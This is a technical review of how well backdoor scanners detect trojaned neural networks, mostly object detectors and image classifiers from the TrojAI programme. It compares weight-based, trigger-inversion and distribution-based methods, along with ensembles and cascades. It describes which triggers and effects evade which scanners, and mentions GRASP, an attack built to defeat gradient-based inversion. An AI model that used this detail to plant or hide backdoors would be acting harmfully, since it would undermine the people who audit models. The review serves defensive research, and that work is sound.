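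The five weaker scanners were about three times as sensitive as the best ones to the properties in the study. The dataset hardly affected the best scanners, but it did affect those from both weaker teams. The institute's scanners were also sensitive to the trigger's appearance and had particular trouble when it was a grey polygon or one with few sides. If these were its weight-statistics scanners, as their scores suggest, then a weight-based scanner can still depend on what the trigger looks like.

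### Why linear weight classification collapsed

NIST changed the images, architectures, effects and number of reference models at once, so no experiment isolates a single cause. Comparisons with other results can still help narrow down the cause.

Cheng and colleagues attribute the change to the models' large capacity, which they put at 35 million parameters for SSD and 44 million for Faster R-CNN. But size alone cannot explain it, because round 10 used the same two architectures and its backdoors could be detected from the weights.

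Spare capacity could have changed without any change in size. Majurski (2023) announced round 13 for NIST in *object-detection-feb2023 is Live on the leaderboard* and described its models as having more spare capacity than those trained on COCO. A model that recognises five signs presumably needs less of its network than one that recognises 80 kinds of everyday object. The lower accuracy on models with few classes fits this account. However, ten of the 15 scanners included in that figure came from the trigger-inversion team, and the capacity argument concerns weight-based scanners.

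The stronger objection to the idea that spare capacity hid the backdoors is that weight statistics still reached 0.75. If the backdoors had been completely hidden, no summary of the weights would have found them. Spare capacity may have weakened the signal, but some of it remained and linear classification missed it.

Round 13 supplied too few reference models for Huster and colleagues' method, which needs about 50 per architecture and had between 31 and 47. This is a handicap, but in round 15 the method scored 0.97 on question-answering models with only 120 reference models for three architectures, so a shortage of this size doesn't normally reduce its performance to chance.

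The raw count may understate the problem in round 13 because the models varied so much. Of the 43 Faster R-CNN models, 28 were trained on synthetic scenes and 15 on aerial photographs. Only 19 were backdoored, and these were split among four effects. Across all architectures, the training set had about 16 examples each of false objects and moved boxes, or roughly five of each per architecture. A linear classifier that selects 1,000 weights from tens of millions is unlikely to learn what five examples have in common.

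Nobody has published linear classification's results for each effect, so it is unknown how much the additional kinds of effect influence its performance. Round 10 shows that some effects can be much harder to detect than others. ODSCAN still detected most backdoors with the new effects, finding 14 of the 16 that create false objects and all 15 that move boxes among the training models. It has an advantage because it treats every effect as a change of class, whereas a weight classifier has to learn from examples how each effect changes the parameters.

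Huster and colleagues explain the result by saying that the training and test models came from different distributions and had different triggers. NIST's records partly support this. The data record for the training set mentions aerial images and synthetic scenes built from Cityscapes, a set of street photographs. NIST's page for the whole round also lists backgrounds from the video game GTA5. The sensitivity study, which left out the training models, includes results for a dataset labelled "PCB", which neither NIST page lists. If the GTA5 and PCB models were only in the test set, the scanners had no clean examples of them to learn from. These are also the datasets on which the two weaker teams had trouble.

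Linear classification also apparently found a pattern that worked on the training models and failed on the test models. Its main version was confident and often wrong, with a cross-entropy of 1.14, much worse than the 0.69 it would have got by answering 0.5 every time. Huster and colleagues chose how cautious each classifier should be by testing it on held-out training models. If the weights had contained no usable pattern, the best-scoring setting would have kept every answer near 0.5. The overconfidence could also have arisen if the method selected its 1,000 weights before any models were held out, because the selection would then have used those models' labels.

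A difference in triggers is less likely to fully explain why the sorted version of the method scored only 0.53 in round 13. In Huster and colleagues' experiment with pictures of clothing, that version scored 0.83 or more on an unseen trigger.

The rounds also seem to have differed in how far training moved the models from their pretrained starting points. PyTorch's public versions of SSD and Faster R-CNN were already trained on COCO. If round 10's models started from these, they needed little more training, and the study's dividing line of four epochs suggests that they got little. The backdoor could then have caused a large part of the change in a backdoored model's weights. In round 13, where the dividing line is 51 epochs, the models also had to learn new signs or aerial objects, which would have changed many more weights. This would explain why subtracting the reference model helped only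 in round 10, but it remains a conjecture because no one has measured how far the weights moved.

The mismatch between training and test models is the most likely reason linear classification fell to chance level. Spare capacity and the small, varied reference set probably also contributed, and may explain why even weight statistics reached only 0.75. The institute's 15 qualifying scanners in round 10 had averaged 0.92.

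NIST has published round 13's training models, so it would be fairly easy to check whether the shift to new images caused the failure by training the linear classifier on most of those models and testing it on the rest. A high score would confirm that the shift was the cause, while a score near 0.5 would mean that the method fails on round 13's models even without a shift.

### Running a scanner unchanged

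The test team tried finished scanners on unfamiliar models, but only with image classifiers. It ran the scanners that teams submitted to rounds 2, 3 and 4 on the models from all three rounds.

Most entries did worse on rounds other than the one they were entered in. The ARM-UCSD team's round 3 entries did well on round 3 but poorly on rounds 2 and 4, and SRI's round 4 entries did well on round 4 but poorly on rounds 2 and 3. The Perspecta-PurdueRutgers team improved as the programme went on. Its round 2 scanners failed on round 4, but some of its round 4 scanners did well on rounds 2 and 4 and reasonably on round 3. Reese and colleagues count this as a success for the programme, although by round 4 the team had already seen training models from the earlier rounds.

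That team was probably using K-Arm, which classifies models by a fixed size threshold, while SRI at the time passed its reconstructed triggers to a network trained on reference models. The result therefore fits the idea that the trained part of a scanner is what fails to carry over, but Reese and colleagues identify the entries by team, not by method. They also measured cross-entropy, so a scanner that scored poorly on another round may still have ranked the models in roughly the right order.

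The test team also checked whether scanners had overfitted to the models available to their developers. In round 4, three early entries from Perspecta-PurdueRutgers scored very well on the training models but poorly on the hidden ones. The next entry did worse on the training models but better on the hidden ones, and was the first to meet the round's target. Scores on the test set were not noticeably better than on the holdout set, so the teams do not seem to have exploited repeated submissions to the server. This is mildly reassuring about the object-detection scores, which also come from the test server, but the check covered only round 4.

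For object detectors, ODSCAN's own developers ran the closest thing to a test on an unfamiliar architecture. They trained ten clean and ten backdoored models with YOLOv3, an architecture that neither TrojAI round included. The trigger made the model give every object in the image the same wrong label. ODSCAN found nine of the ten backdoors and flagged none of the clean models. The images were the familiar synthetic scenes, so only the architecture was new.

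Linear weight classification could not be tested this way without YOLOv3 reference models, because it needs layers of the same shape. SRI designed its histogram scanner for new architectures. It summarises each layer separately and ignores their order, so it can process a network of any depth. This flexibility may have reduced its accuracy. The scanner scored 0.88 in round 10 and 0.68 in round 11, where linear classification scored 0.96 and 0.99. Reese and colleagues suspect that ignoring layer order discards too much information, or that histograms contain too little.

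A trained scanner can work in new settings if it measures suitable properties. Outside computer vision, SRI built one for game-playing agents that must avoid lava. It measures how strongly small changes in an agent's observations affect its choice of action and its estimate of how well it is doing. A network trained on known clean and backdoored agents then uses these measurements to classify the agent. The scanner's ROC-AUC was 0.99 on the agents it was built for and 0.98, without retuning, on agents from randomised versions of the game. The task stayed the same, so the change was much smaller than the one between rounds 10 and 13.

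The test team got no scores when it tried to run earlier scanners on round 11's classifiers, because PyTorch had changed and the scanners could not load the new models.

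## Which backdoors each kind of method misses

Contest scores average over mixtures of backdoors, so a scanner with a good score can still miss one type almost every time. A defender who does not know what the attacker chose needs separate results for each effect, such as disappearance or a false object, and for each form of trigger, such as a patch or a colour filter. Most such results for object detectors are for behavioural methods. The weight-based scores from TrojAI's two detector rounds each cover a mixture of effects.

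### The four TrojAI effects

Cheng and colleagues break down the results of ODSCAN, their trigger-inversion scanner, on the training models from both rounds.

| Effect | Backdoored models | Found | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misclassification | 52 | 50 | 96.2% |
| Disappearance | 47 | 44 | 93.6% |
| False object | 16 | 14 | 87.5% |
| Moved box | 15 | 15 | 100% |

The counts add up to 130 models, while the paper's other results fit 129, so one model may appear twice.

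The differences between effects could easily be chance. The 95% confidence interval is 62% to 98% for 14 successes out of 16, and 78% to 100% for 15 out of 15. False objects may still be harder to find, possibly because ODSCAN's shortlist relies on the link that poisoning creates between the source and target classes. If the detector reports the trigger itself as an object, no source object has such a link, so a random patch exposes the target class only if it happens to resemble the trigger.

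In one of the models ODSCAN missed, none of the 30 random patches it tried per class was close enough to the trigger, so the target class never reached the shortlist. With 500 patches per class, one came close and the target class stood out, but this takes about 17 times as many trials.

The perfect result for moved boxes appears to conflict with another failure that Cheng and colleagues describe. ODSCAN missed a model in which the trigger shifts the box around a road sign but works reliably only when it covers the whole sign. When the trigger covered part of the sign, it succeeded half the time, below ODSCAN's threshold of 60%. They argue that such a backdoor is not legitimate, because the trigger hides the object it attacks. Elsewhere they describe the same model as a false-object backdoor. If the table counts it that way, the two failures they discuss are the two missed false objects,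 and there is no conflict with the result for moved boxes.

Backdoors that cause misclassification were the hardest for the successful scanners in round 10 to detect. ODSCAN did not have this weakness, although its thresholds were set on the same models whose results appear in the table. The difficulty therefore probably came from how the other scanners worked rather than from misclassification itself.

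### Attacks on the whole scene

All four effects in the table can be confined to one object, but Wang and colleagues, who developed DistScan, tested three attacks that affect the whole image: SPONGE, which fills it with false boxes; BLINDING, which hides every object; and global misclassification, which gives every object the same wrong label. For each pairing of image collection and detector, they trained 18 clean models and 18 backdoored models per attack, 288 models in all. They kept a backdoored model only if the trigger cut its mean average precision (mAP) to below 0.05.

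The table compares DistScan, which checks class frequencies before non-maximum suppression, with ODSCAN and with MIA, which checks for disagreement between the two stages of a detector. It shows the share of models each method classified correctly, with the PASCAL VOC figure first and the COCO figure second.

| Attack | DistScan, YOLOv5 | DistScan, Faster R-CNN | MIA, Faster R-CNN | ODSCAN, both detectors |
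|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPONGE | 100% / 100% | 97.2% / 91.7% | 50.0% / 50.0% | 50.0% / 50.0% |
| BLINDING | 100% / 97.2% | 100% / 94.4% | 88.9% / 77.8% | 50.0% / 50.0% |
| Global misclassification | 100% / 91.7% | 91.7% / 100% | 86.1% / 58.3% | 50.0% / 50.0% |

ODSCAN labelled every model clean, so it missed all 216 backdoored models. It still scored 50% accuracy because half the models in each test were clean. DistScan found 204 of the 216. MIA, which cannot run on YOLOv5, averaged 68.5% accuracy on Faster R-CNN.

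These accuracies overstate how well DistScan and MIA detect backdoors, because Wang and colleagues tuned the thresholds on the models under test. They also seem to have tuned them separately for each attack, which a defender who doesn't know the attack could not do. The evidence is that the same 18 clean COCO models produce one false alarm in DistScan's BLINDING test and none in the other two.

The size of this advantage is easy to calculate for a scanner whose scores are pure noise. With n clean and n backdoored models, the best threshold gives an average accuracy of

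$$\frac12+\frac{1}{4n}\left(\frac{4^n}{\binom{2n}{n}}-1\right)$$

For n = 18 this is 59%. MIA's 58.3% for global misclassification on COCO is therefore no better than noise. DistScan's results are far above that level, and its ROC-AUC, which needs no threshold, was between 0.91 and 1.00 in all twelve tests.

MIA's ROC-AUC on SPONGE was 0.00 for both image collections, which means that every backdoored model had less disagreement between its stages than every clean one. This is the reverse of the pattern MIA is designed to detect. Wang and colleagues take the score as a sign that the signal is unreliable, but a test that also flagged unusually low disagreement could have found all 36 SPONGE models, given an equally well-chosen threshold.

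The BLINDING results follow a similar pattern. On PASCAL VOC, MIA found 14 of 18 backdoored models without a false alarm, yet its ROC-AUC was only 0.79. If the other four models' scores had been spread evenly among those of the clean models, the ROC-AUC would have been about 0.89, so they must have scored lower than nearly all of the clean models.

MIA was also used outside the conditions it was designed for. *Towards Robust Object Detection*, which introduced it, measured the disagreement on images that contain the trigger, which a defender scanning a model before use does not have. The paper tested one attack, disappearance, with a white patch covering 1% of the object's box. Across four two-stage detectors, the average disagreement was 0.46–0.55 in the clean condition and 0.61–0.72 in the poisoned one, so a threshold of 0.58 separated the two. Wang and colleagues assume the defender has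 only clean images, so they probably ran MIA without the triggered images that produced this gap.

### Object-level attacks and newer detectors

Wang and colleagues extended the comparison to 360 more models trained on PASCAL VOC. They added three attacks from *BadDet* (object generation, regional misclassification and disappearance) and two object detectors, YOLOv8 and DETR. The mean ROC-AUC was 0.87 for DistScan, 0.73 for MIA and 0.58 for ODSCAN, and DistScan scored highest in all 18 new settings.

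DistScan's lead was smaller than in the first comparison, where its mean was 0.97. A backdoor that affects one class near a patch probably disturbs the overall class frequencies less than one that affects every object, but the new detectors may also have contributed to the smaller lead.

The three averages do not cover the same models. MIA needs a region proposal network, so its 0.73 presumably comes from the three new Faster R-CNN settings alone.

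ODSCAN's 0.58 is surprisingly low. Judging by the numbers of attacks and detectors, 12 of the 18 new settings used the three *BadDet* attacks and six used scene-level attacks on the new detectors. If ODSCAN scored 0.5 on those six, as it effectively did on the earlier scene-level attacks, it averaged about 0.62 on the 12 *BadDet* settings. ODSCAN was built to find the kinds of backdoor used in those 12 settings, and it averaged 0.935 on TrojAI's models.

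### The conflict over global misclassification

For global misclassification, the two teams report opposite results with the same scanner.

| | Cheng and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoors ODSCAN found | 29 of 30 | 0 of 72 |
| False alarms | None | None |
| Images | Synthetic street scenes | PASCAL VOC and COCO photographs |
| Detectors | SSD, Faster R-CNN, YOLOv3 | YOLOv5, Faster R-CNN |
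| Triggers | Set-up from *BadDet* | Random choice of pattern, size and position |
| Strength of the attack | 84–96% success | mAP below 0.05 on triggered images |
| ODSCAN's decision rule | 60% success and 0.8 confidence | Threshold with the best accuracy |

Wang and colleagues attribute the failure mainly to the nature of scene-level attacks, which they argue offer no particular pair of classes for ODSCAN's shortlist. This explains SPONGE well, because its false boxes can belong to any class, but it does not fit global misclassification, which has a definite target. In a detector with 20 classes, all 19 pairs that lead to the target are correct, so the shortlist should be more likely to include a correct one. Cheng and colleagues make much the same point when they describe the attack as ordinary misclassification applied to more objects.

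These triggers work from anywhere in the image, including near the object, where ODSCAN looks for them. The second part of the explanation, that ODSCAN expects the trigger to be near the object, therefore doesn't account for the missed backdoors. Position could be an obstacle only if the detector had learned to respond to the trigger in one fixed place, such as a corner of the image.

Differences in photographs and detectors cannot explain the whole gap either. In TrojAI's round 10, ODSCAN found all 36 backdoored Faster R-CNN models trained on COCO. Wang and colleagues used Faster R-CNN and COCO too, but ODSCAN found none of their 54 backdoored models. Cheng and colleagues also tried real driving photographs from the KITTI collection, with a backdoor that turns pedestrians into cars, and ODSCAN classified 95% of the 20 models correctly. YOLOv5 could be a special case, because YOLO detectors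 score whether a box contains an object separately from its class, which requires adapting ODSCAN's background class.

As published, ODSCAN optimises the colours across the whole patch, which contradicts Wang and colleagues' claim that it can recover only single-colour patches and therefore fails on patterns such as a chessboard. Cheng and colleagues used it to recover a hollow circle, a random polygon and a miniature traffic sign, and each recovered patch worked on every image. However, they told ODSCAN the correct target class in this test, and the recovered patches had confidences of only 0.84 to 0.88, just above the required 0.8. The search can therefore handle complicated patches, but a full scan might still miss them.

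Trigger size is a more likely obstacle. ODSCAN searches for a patch of roughly fixed width and finds few backdoors when that width is far too large. Wang and colleagues varied the size of their triggers but kept ODSCAN's published settings. They report that raising the number of optimisation rounds from 30 to 100 did not help, as would be expected if ODSCAN was searching for a patch of the wrong size.

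The scanner may also not have been working properly. On TrojAI's clean COCO models, ODSCAN raised false alarms about 3% of the time. At that rate, it should have raised about eight alarms on 288 models even if it could not recognise any backdoors, but it raised none.

ODSCAN also does not seem to have benefited from the choice of threshold. With 18 models of each kind, there is an 18-in-19 chance that some threshold would lift even a random score above 50%. ODSCAN got exactly 50% twelve times, so it almost certainly gave every model the same label, probably by applying its usual fixed rule.

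The poor results on object-level attacks in the extension support the same conclusion. Something other than the scene-level effect made ODSCAN fail, most likely a mismatch between the triggers and its settings or a mistake in running it. Its failures on SPONGE and BLINDING come from the same experiment, so they are open to some of the same doubt, although no other team has reported a success on those attacks.

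### What a fair rerun would need

A new comparison should start by running ODSCAN on some of the 30 models that Cheng and colleagues used, to check that the software reproduces their result. It should then test the models from Wang and colleagues by pasting the true triggers onto clean images and applying ODSCAN's decision rule. If even the true trigger gives less than 0.8 confidence, ODSCAN cannot flag the model by finding that trigger.

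If the true triggers pass, the testers can give ODSCAN the correct class pair, position and size, then withhold these one at a time and identify the obstacle from the step at which detection collapses. They should also run DistScan on TrojAI's models, and use separate models to set one threshold per method, which they then apply to every attack.

The rerun should include a weight-based method. The published comparison has none, so it cannot show whether scene-level backdoors are easier to find in a detector's parameters than in its behaviour. In principle, reading the weights avoids the problems that ODSCAN is supposed to have with these backdoors. The existing models would almost be enough for a first test. Linear weight classification needs about 50 reference models per architecture, and the main comparison has 72 for each combination of detector and image collection, though only 18 of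 them are clean.

### Patches, colour filters and other triggers

The form of the trigger also affects detection, and the best evidence for this comes from classifiers. TrojAI's round 11 included triggers that apply a colour filter, such as a sepia tone, to the whole image. Reese and colleagues point out that many trigger-inversion methods assume the trigger is a compact patch, which a filter is not, so one would expect filters to be harder to find.

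Across 96 successful scanners from six teams, accuracy on backdoored models was more than 20 points lower when none of the model's triggers was a whole-image filter. Reese and colleagues conclude that changing the entire image is a less effective way to evade detection than making a small, local change. Polygons and filters applied to only part of an image were among the harder triggers to detect.

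A model with more triggers is more likely to have a filter as one of them, but this is unlikely to explain the gap, because the number of triggers hardly affected accuracy in this round.

For trigger inversion, one possible reason is that a filter is a simpler thing to search for, once the scanner allows for it. A linear change of colour such as sepia has the form

$$x'_p = A\,x_p + b$$

where $x_p$ holds the red, green and blue values of pixel p, A is a 3 × 3 matrix and b is a list of three offsets. The same 12 numbers apply to every pixel, so there is no position to find. A patch of 15 × 15 pixels has 675 colour values, and its position and outline are also unknown.

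The result pools all 96 scanners, so it does not show whether filters help weight-based or behavioural methods more. Only nine scanners came from the team that included ODSCAN's developers, and 18 came from the International Computer Science Institute, which worked with weight statistics. Which trigger is harder to find seems to depend on the method. In an earlier round, Trojan Signatures, the outlier test on the last layer, showed the reverse pattern and missed more of the models with filters than of those with polygons.

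For object detectors, the closest evidence comes from a single model. Cheng and colleagues trained an SSD detector with a random pattern spread over the whole image as its trigger. ODSCAN picked the right pair of classes, but the patch it recovered worked on only 10% of images, with a confidence of 0.13. When they removed ODSCAN's restriction to polygons, the recovered trigger worked on every image, with a confidence of 0.94. The unrestricted version finds far fewer polygon triggers, so a defender could run both versions, which would take roughly twice the computation.

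Cheng and colleagues consider whole-image triggers unlikely in practice, because an attacker can stick a patch on a real object but cannot easily change an entire scene. This is reasonable for a car's camera, but less so where the attacker can edit the image file before the detector processes it.

A trigger can also be a pair of ordinary objects. In a clean-image backdoor, the attacker changes only the labels, so that the backdoor activates when two objects, such as a traffic light and a road sign, appear together. ODSCAN identified 39 of the 40 detectors that had such backdoors, which either changed an object's class or created a false object. According to Cheng and colleagues, ODSCAN's search produces a patch that resembles one of the two objects, which is enough to activate the backdoor.

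The weaker scanners in TrojAI's round 13 had trouble with small patches. Reese and colleagues found that the trigger's minimum size affected the scanners from both SRI and the International Computer Science Institute, and more strongly as that minimum shrank. SRI's scanners were more consistent when the trigger polygon had some texture. Almost nothing about the trigger's appearance affected the best scanners.

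All these tests use backdoors built without a particular scanner in mind, or with only mild countermeasures. Attackers who know how a scanner works have made both weight-based and behavioural methods less effective.

### Coverage by effect and trigger

The table gives the number of backdoored models found, where separate counts exist. "Tested, mixed" means researchers tested the method on this type of backdoor, but the scores above are averages over several types. "Not compared" means the tests described above for that type included no weight-based method. The weight-based column combines results from several scanners, so a single scanner may not cover every row.

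| Backdoor | ODSCAN | DistScan | MIA | Weight-based methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Effects in object detectors* | | | | |
| Misclassification near the trigger | Tested: 50 of 52 | Tested, mixed | Tested, mixed | Tested, mixed |
| Disappearance near the trigger | Tested: 44 of 47 | Tested, mixed | Tested: backdoors detected in all four detector designs, using triggered images | Tested, mixed |
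| False object | Tested: 14 of 16 | Tested, mixed | Tested, mixed | Tested, mixed |
| Moved box | Tested: 15 of 15 | Untested | Untested | Tested, mixed |
| Global misclassification | Disputed: 29 of 30 or 0 of 72 | Tested: 66 of 72 | Tested: 31 of 36, with many false alarms on COCO | Not compared |
| BLINDING | Failed: 0 of 72 | Tested: 70 of 72 | Tested: 24 of 36 | Not compared |
| SPONGE | Failed: 0 of 72 | Tested: 68 of 72 | Failed: 0 of 36 | Not compared |
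| *Forms of trigger* | | | | |
| Small patch | Tested | Tested | Tested | Tested |
| Pattern over the whole image | Failed on the one model tested | Untested | Untested | Tested on classifiers |
| Colour filter over the whole image | Untested | Untested | Untested | Tested on classifiers |
| Two ordinary objects together | Tested: 39 of 40 | Untested | Untested | Not compared |

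## Whether combining detectors widens coverage

ODSCAN found most backdoors that act near an object but none of the SPONGE or BLINDING models, nearly all of which DistScan found. A defender who has the resources to run both scanners therefore has good reason to do so. Pairing a behavioural scanner with a weight-based one looks even more promising, because the two examine different evidence. According to Reese and colleagues, they also suit different models, with weight analysis doing best on small or fine-tuned ones and trigger inversion on large ones and those trained from scratch.

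Detectors that use different evidence can still make the same mistakes. A backdoor that works only weakly may leave a faint trace in the weights and also have a trigger that is hard to reconstruct.

### When a second scanner helps

Suppose two scanners each miss 20% of backdoored models, and the defender rejects a model if either scanner flags it. If the misses are independent, both scanners miss 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the backdoored models. If they miss exactly the same models, 20% still get through and the second scanner has added nothing. Between these cases, the result depends on the correlation ρ between the two scanners' misses:

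$$P(\text{both miss}) = 0.2^2 + \rho \times 0.2 \times 0.8 = 0.04 + 0.16\rho$$

At ρ = 0.5, 12% get through, so half of the possible gain is lost.

Rejecting a model when either scanner flags it raises the false alarm rate. If each scanner wrongly flags 5% of clean models, the pair wrongly flags 9.75% when the errors are independent and 10% when they never coincide. The defender could instead reject a model only when both scanners flag it. If errors are independent and each scanner misses 20% of backdoored models, this lowers false alarms to 0.25% but raises missed backdoors to 36%.

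Stacking replaces these fixed rules with a second classifier. Its inputs are the scores of several detectors, and it learns from labelled models how much weight to give each score.

Reese and colleagues use Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785 to explain why combining detectors might work. If voters are independent and each is right more than half the time, a majority vote becomes almost certain to be right as the number of voters grows. Three independent detectors that are each right on 80% of models give a majority verdict that is right on 89.6%, and eleven give one that is right on 98.8%. Eleven copies of one detector are still right on 80%. TrojAI teams often submitted several versions of the same scanner, so their entries were far from independent.

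### Stacking in nine TrojAI rounds

The first of the programme's two ensemble studies covered rounds 1 to 9, which tested image classifiers and language models. The test team used the detectors' saved scores rather than rerunning them, and treated every submission as a separate detector. Only submissions with a cross-entropy below 0.44 on the test models qualified, which left between 5 and 20 per round.

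The team tried two ways of combining the scores. LASSO, a form of linear regression, computes a weighted sum and penalises large weights:

$$\min_{b,\beta}\;\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\Big(y_j-b-\sum_i \beta_i s_{ij}\Big)^2+\alpha\sum_i|\beta_i|$$

Here $s_{ij}$ is detector i's score for model j, $y_j$ is 1 for a backdoored model and 0 for a clean one, n is the number of models, and the constant b and weights $\beta_i$ are learned. The penalty, with α = 0.005, tends to set the weights of redundant detectors to zero. The second method reduces the scores to a smaller set of numbers and passes them to a support vector machine (SVM), so every detector contributes.

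Both ensembles learned from the test models, so a fair comparison has to use the holdout models. The table shows cross-entropy on those models, where lower is better.

| Round | Task | Detectors combined | Best single detector | LASSO | SVM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Image classification | 5 | 0.225 | 0.221 | 0.258 |
| 2 | Image classification | 12 | 0.383 | 0.716 | 0.414 |
| 3 | Image classification | 17 | 0.293 | 0.171 | 0.232 |
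| 4 | Image classification | 10 | 0.318 | 0.247 | 0.259 |
| 5 | Sentiment | 20 | 0.241 | 0.152 | 0.179 |
| 6 | Sentiment | 7 | 0.296 | 0.343 | 0.337 |
| 7 | Named entities | 14 | 0.322 | 0.221 | 0.188 |
| 8 | Question answering | 7 | 0.399 | 0.483 | 0.701 |
| 9 | Three language tasks | 13 | 0.391 | 0.487 | 0.605 |

An ensemble had the best score in all nine rounds on the test models but in only five on the holdout models, and its lead in round 1 of the holdout results was negligible. Two of the losing scores, 0.716 and 0.701, are worse than the 0.69 a detector would get by answering 0.5 every time. In their discussion, Reese and colleagues count round 6 as a success on the holdout models, but in their results both ensembles scored worse than the best single detector.

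The comparison slightly favours the single detectors, because the table shows the best one, chosen with hindsight. A defender would have had to choose by test score. Choosing that way would change only the round 1 result, which the SVM would have won.

Overfitting probably caused the losses. Between the test and holdout models, cross-entropy changed by an average of 14% for the best single detectors, 51% for LASSO and 60% for the SVM. Reese and colleagues conclude that the single detectors were more reliable.

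They also blame correlation between the detectors. The average correlation between two detectors' scores ranged from 0.68 to 0.87 across rounds and sets of models. These figures overstate how many mistakes the detectors shared, because two accurate detectors agree whenever both are right. If half the models are backdoored and two yes-or-no detectors are each wrong on 10% of models, with independent errors, their verdicts still have a correlation of 0.64. The study does not give the correlation between the detectors' errors, which is the one that matters.

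Another problem is that a combiner can lower cross-entropy by adjusting the probabilities without changing any verdict. Suppose a detector is right on 95% of models but always reports 0.7 or 0.3, which gives a cross-entropy of 0.40. If a second classifier learns to turn these outputs into 0.95 and 0.05, the cross-entropy falls to 0.20, although the detector still finds the same backdoors. The study does not report how many backdoors the ensembles found that single detectors had missed.

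### Ensembles within and across teams

The second study used random forests, whose decision trees each apply a series of tests, such as whether a particular detector's score is above 0.67. This suits detectors with very different outputs. In round 3, some detectors output only 0.1 or 0.9, while others output a different probability for each of the 288 test models.

The study covered 17 eligible detectors from three teams in round 3 and seven from two teams in round 6. To find a smaller set that worked as well, the test team grouped detectors that ranked the models in similar orders and took the best from each group. It then removed detectors whose scores it could shuffle without much loss of accuracy. In round 3, this procedure initially chose only one detector from the team with yes-or-no outputs, so the test team reconsidered more of that team's detectors and kept one.

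| Detectors in the forest | Round 3 cross-entropy | Round 6 cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| All eligible detectors | 0.148 (17 detectors) | 0.203 (7 detectors) |
| Small selection across teams | 0.149 (5) | 0.218 (4) |
| Team A only | 0.295 (5) | – |
| Team B only | 0.233 (9) | 0.280 (4) |
| Team C only | 0.380 (3) | 0.329 (3) |

Forests that drew on several teams beat every single-team forest on holdout models in both rounds. This comparison is fairer than the one with single detectors because every forest had the same chance to adjust its probabilities.

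The gain came more from combining different teams' detectors than from using more detectors. In round 3, five detectors from three teams did much better than nine from Team B. In round 6, two detectors from each team beat four from Team B.

The test team repeated the comparison 1,000 times on random subsets of the models. The 95% confidence interval for the advantage of all detectors over Team B's was 0.081 to 0.084 in round 3 and 0.055 to 0.061 in round 6. The intervals are narrow partly because the subsets overlap heavily, so they are weak evidence of how well the result would hold in a new round. In round 6, the small selection was also steadier, with a worst cross-entropy of 0.327, compared with 0.499 for the forest that used all seven detectors.

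The method of combining scores also matters. In round 6, the seven detectors did worse than the best single detector (0.296) when LASSO or the SVM combined them, but beat it by a clear margin when a random forest did.

### Whether mixing the two kinds of method produced the gain

Neither study classifies the detectors as weight-based or behavioural, so neither directly tests whether the two kinds complement each other. The team names and scores give some clues.

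In round 4, the ensemble included detectors from Perspecta-PurdueRutgers and SRI. Their best scores match those that Reese and colleagues list for the two groups' trigger-inversion methods, so the improvement from 0.318 to 0.247 may have come largely from combining two versions of trigger inversion. In round 8, the ensemble combined detectors from Perspecta-PurdueRutgers with some from the International Computer Science Institute, which used weight statistics in later rounds. If the institute already did so in round 8, that ensemble scored worse than a single detector even though it used both kinds of evidence.

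Round 3 had the clearest gain on image classifiers, but it is unclear whether Team A's entries were weight-based or behavioural. Team A was probably ARM-UCSD, which included Fields and colleagues, who developed Trojan Signatures, a weight-based method. But researchers on that team also worked on a method that approximates triggers.

Neither study included an object-detection round. The closest evidence comes from a separate analysis by Reese and colleagues, who took each team's best scanner and looked for clean models that at least half of the teams got wrong. In round 10, the first object-detector round, they found eight among 72. If ten teams each wrongly flagged 13% of clean models, roughly the average for successful scanners in that round, and their errors were independent, we would expect fewer than one such model. The teams' false alarms were therefore strongly correlated, and a majority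 vote would repeat many of them. The test team suspected that these models had natural weaknesses that resemble backdoors. The analysis doesn't show whether missed backdoors overlapped as much, or whether weight-based scanners had the same false alarms as behavioural ones.

An attacker can also try to make both kinds of scanner fail on the same model. Researchers at Indiana University developed GRASP, which changes how a backdoored model responds to inputs near the trigger so that gradient-based inversion misses it. According to Reese and colleagues, this did not make the backdoor easier for other defences to counter. An attacker's focus on evading one scanner therefore does not guarantee that a second will catch the backdoor.

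### Running a cheap check first

Scanners can also run one after the other, which saves time. Once trained, a weight-based scanner usually takes seconds or less per model, while trigger inversion on an object detector takes minutes. Reese and colleagues suggest, as future work, pre-screening models with weight analysis and verifying the suspicious ones with trigger inversion, but they report no trial of this.

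The order in which two scanners run determines which mistakes the second can correct. Suppose ten of 1,000 models are backdoored, and a weight-based filter flags 90% of the backdoored models and 20% of the clean ones. Trigger inversion flags 95% of backdoored models and 6% of clean ones, and takes seven minutes per model, close to ODSCAN's published figures. The table gives the expected results if the two scanners' errors are independent.

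| Arrangement | Backdoors found (of 10) | False alarms (of 990) | Inversion time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inversion on every model | 9.5 | 59 | 117 hours |
| Inversion only on models the filter flags; reject if both flag | 8.6 | 12 | 24 hours |
| Inversion only on models the filter clears; reject if either flags | 9.95 | 246 | 93 hours |

The second arrangement cuts the time by four-fifths and avoids most of the false alarms, but a backdoor that the filter misses never reaches the inversion stage. The third catches nearly every backdoor but also rejects a quarter of the clean models, so it makes sense only if models are easy to replace.

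The filter also has to be faster than the detector that follows it. The weight-statistics scanner in TrojAI's round 13 was slower than ODSCAN, so running it first would have saved no time.

A more serious problem arises when the filter's reference models do not match the model under test, as probably happened to the linear classifier of Huster and colleagues in round 13. If a filter no better than chance still flagged a fifth of all models, it would pass only two of the ten backdoored ones to inversion, which would detect 1.9 of them on average. The defender would save as much time as before and see nothing unusual in the number of flagged models. In the third arrangement, the defender would still find 9.6 backdoored models with the same faulty filter, slightly more than with inversion alone, but would needlessly reject many clean ones.

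The linear classifier may fail to run on a model whose architecture differs from those it was trained on, but it still runs when only the training images differ, so the defender gets no warning of the mismatch. Before using a filter to clear models, a defender would need to test it on labelled models of the new kind, which may not exist.

Stacking has the same weakness even when one of the detectors is a trigger-inversion scanner, because the classifier that combines the detectors' outputs also learns from labelled models. In round 13, a combining classifier fitted to the training models could have relied heavily on linear weight classification, whose errors on the test models would then have outweighed ODSCAN's correct answers.
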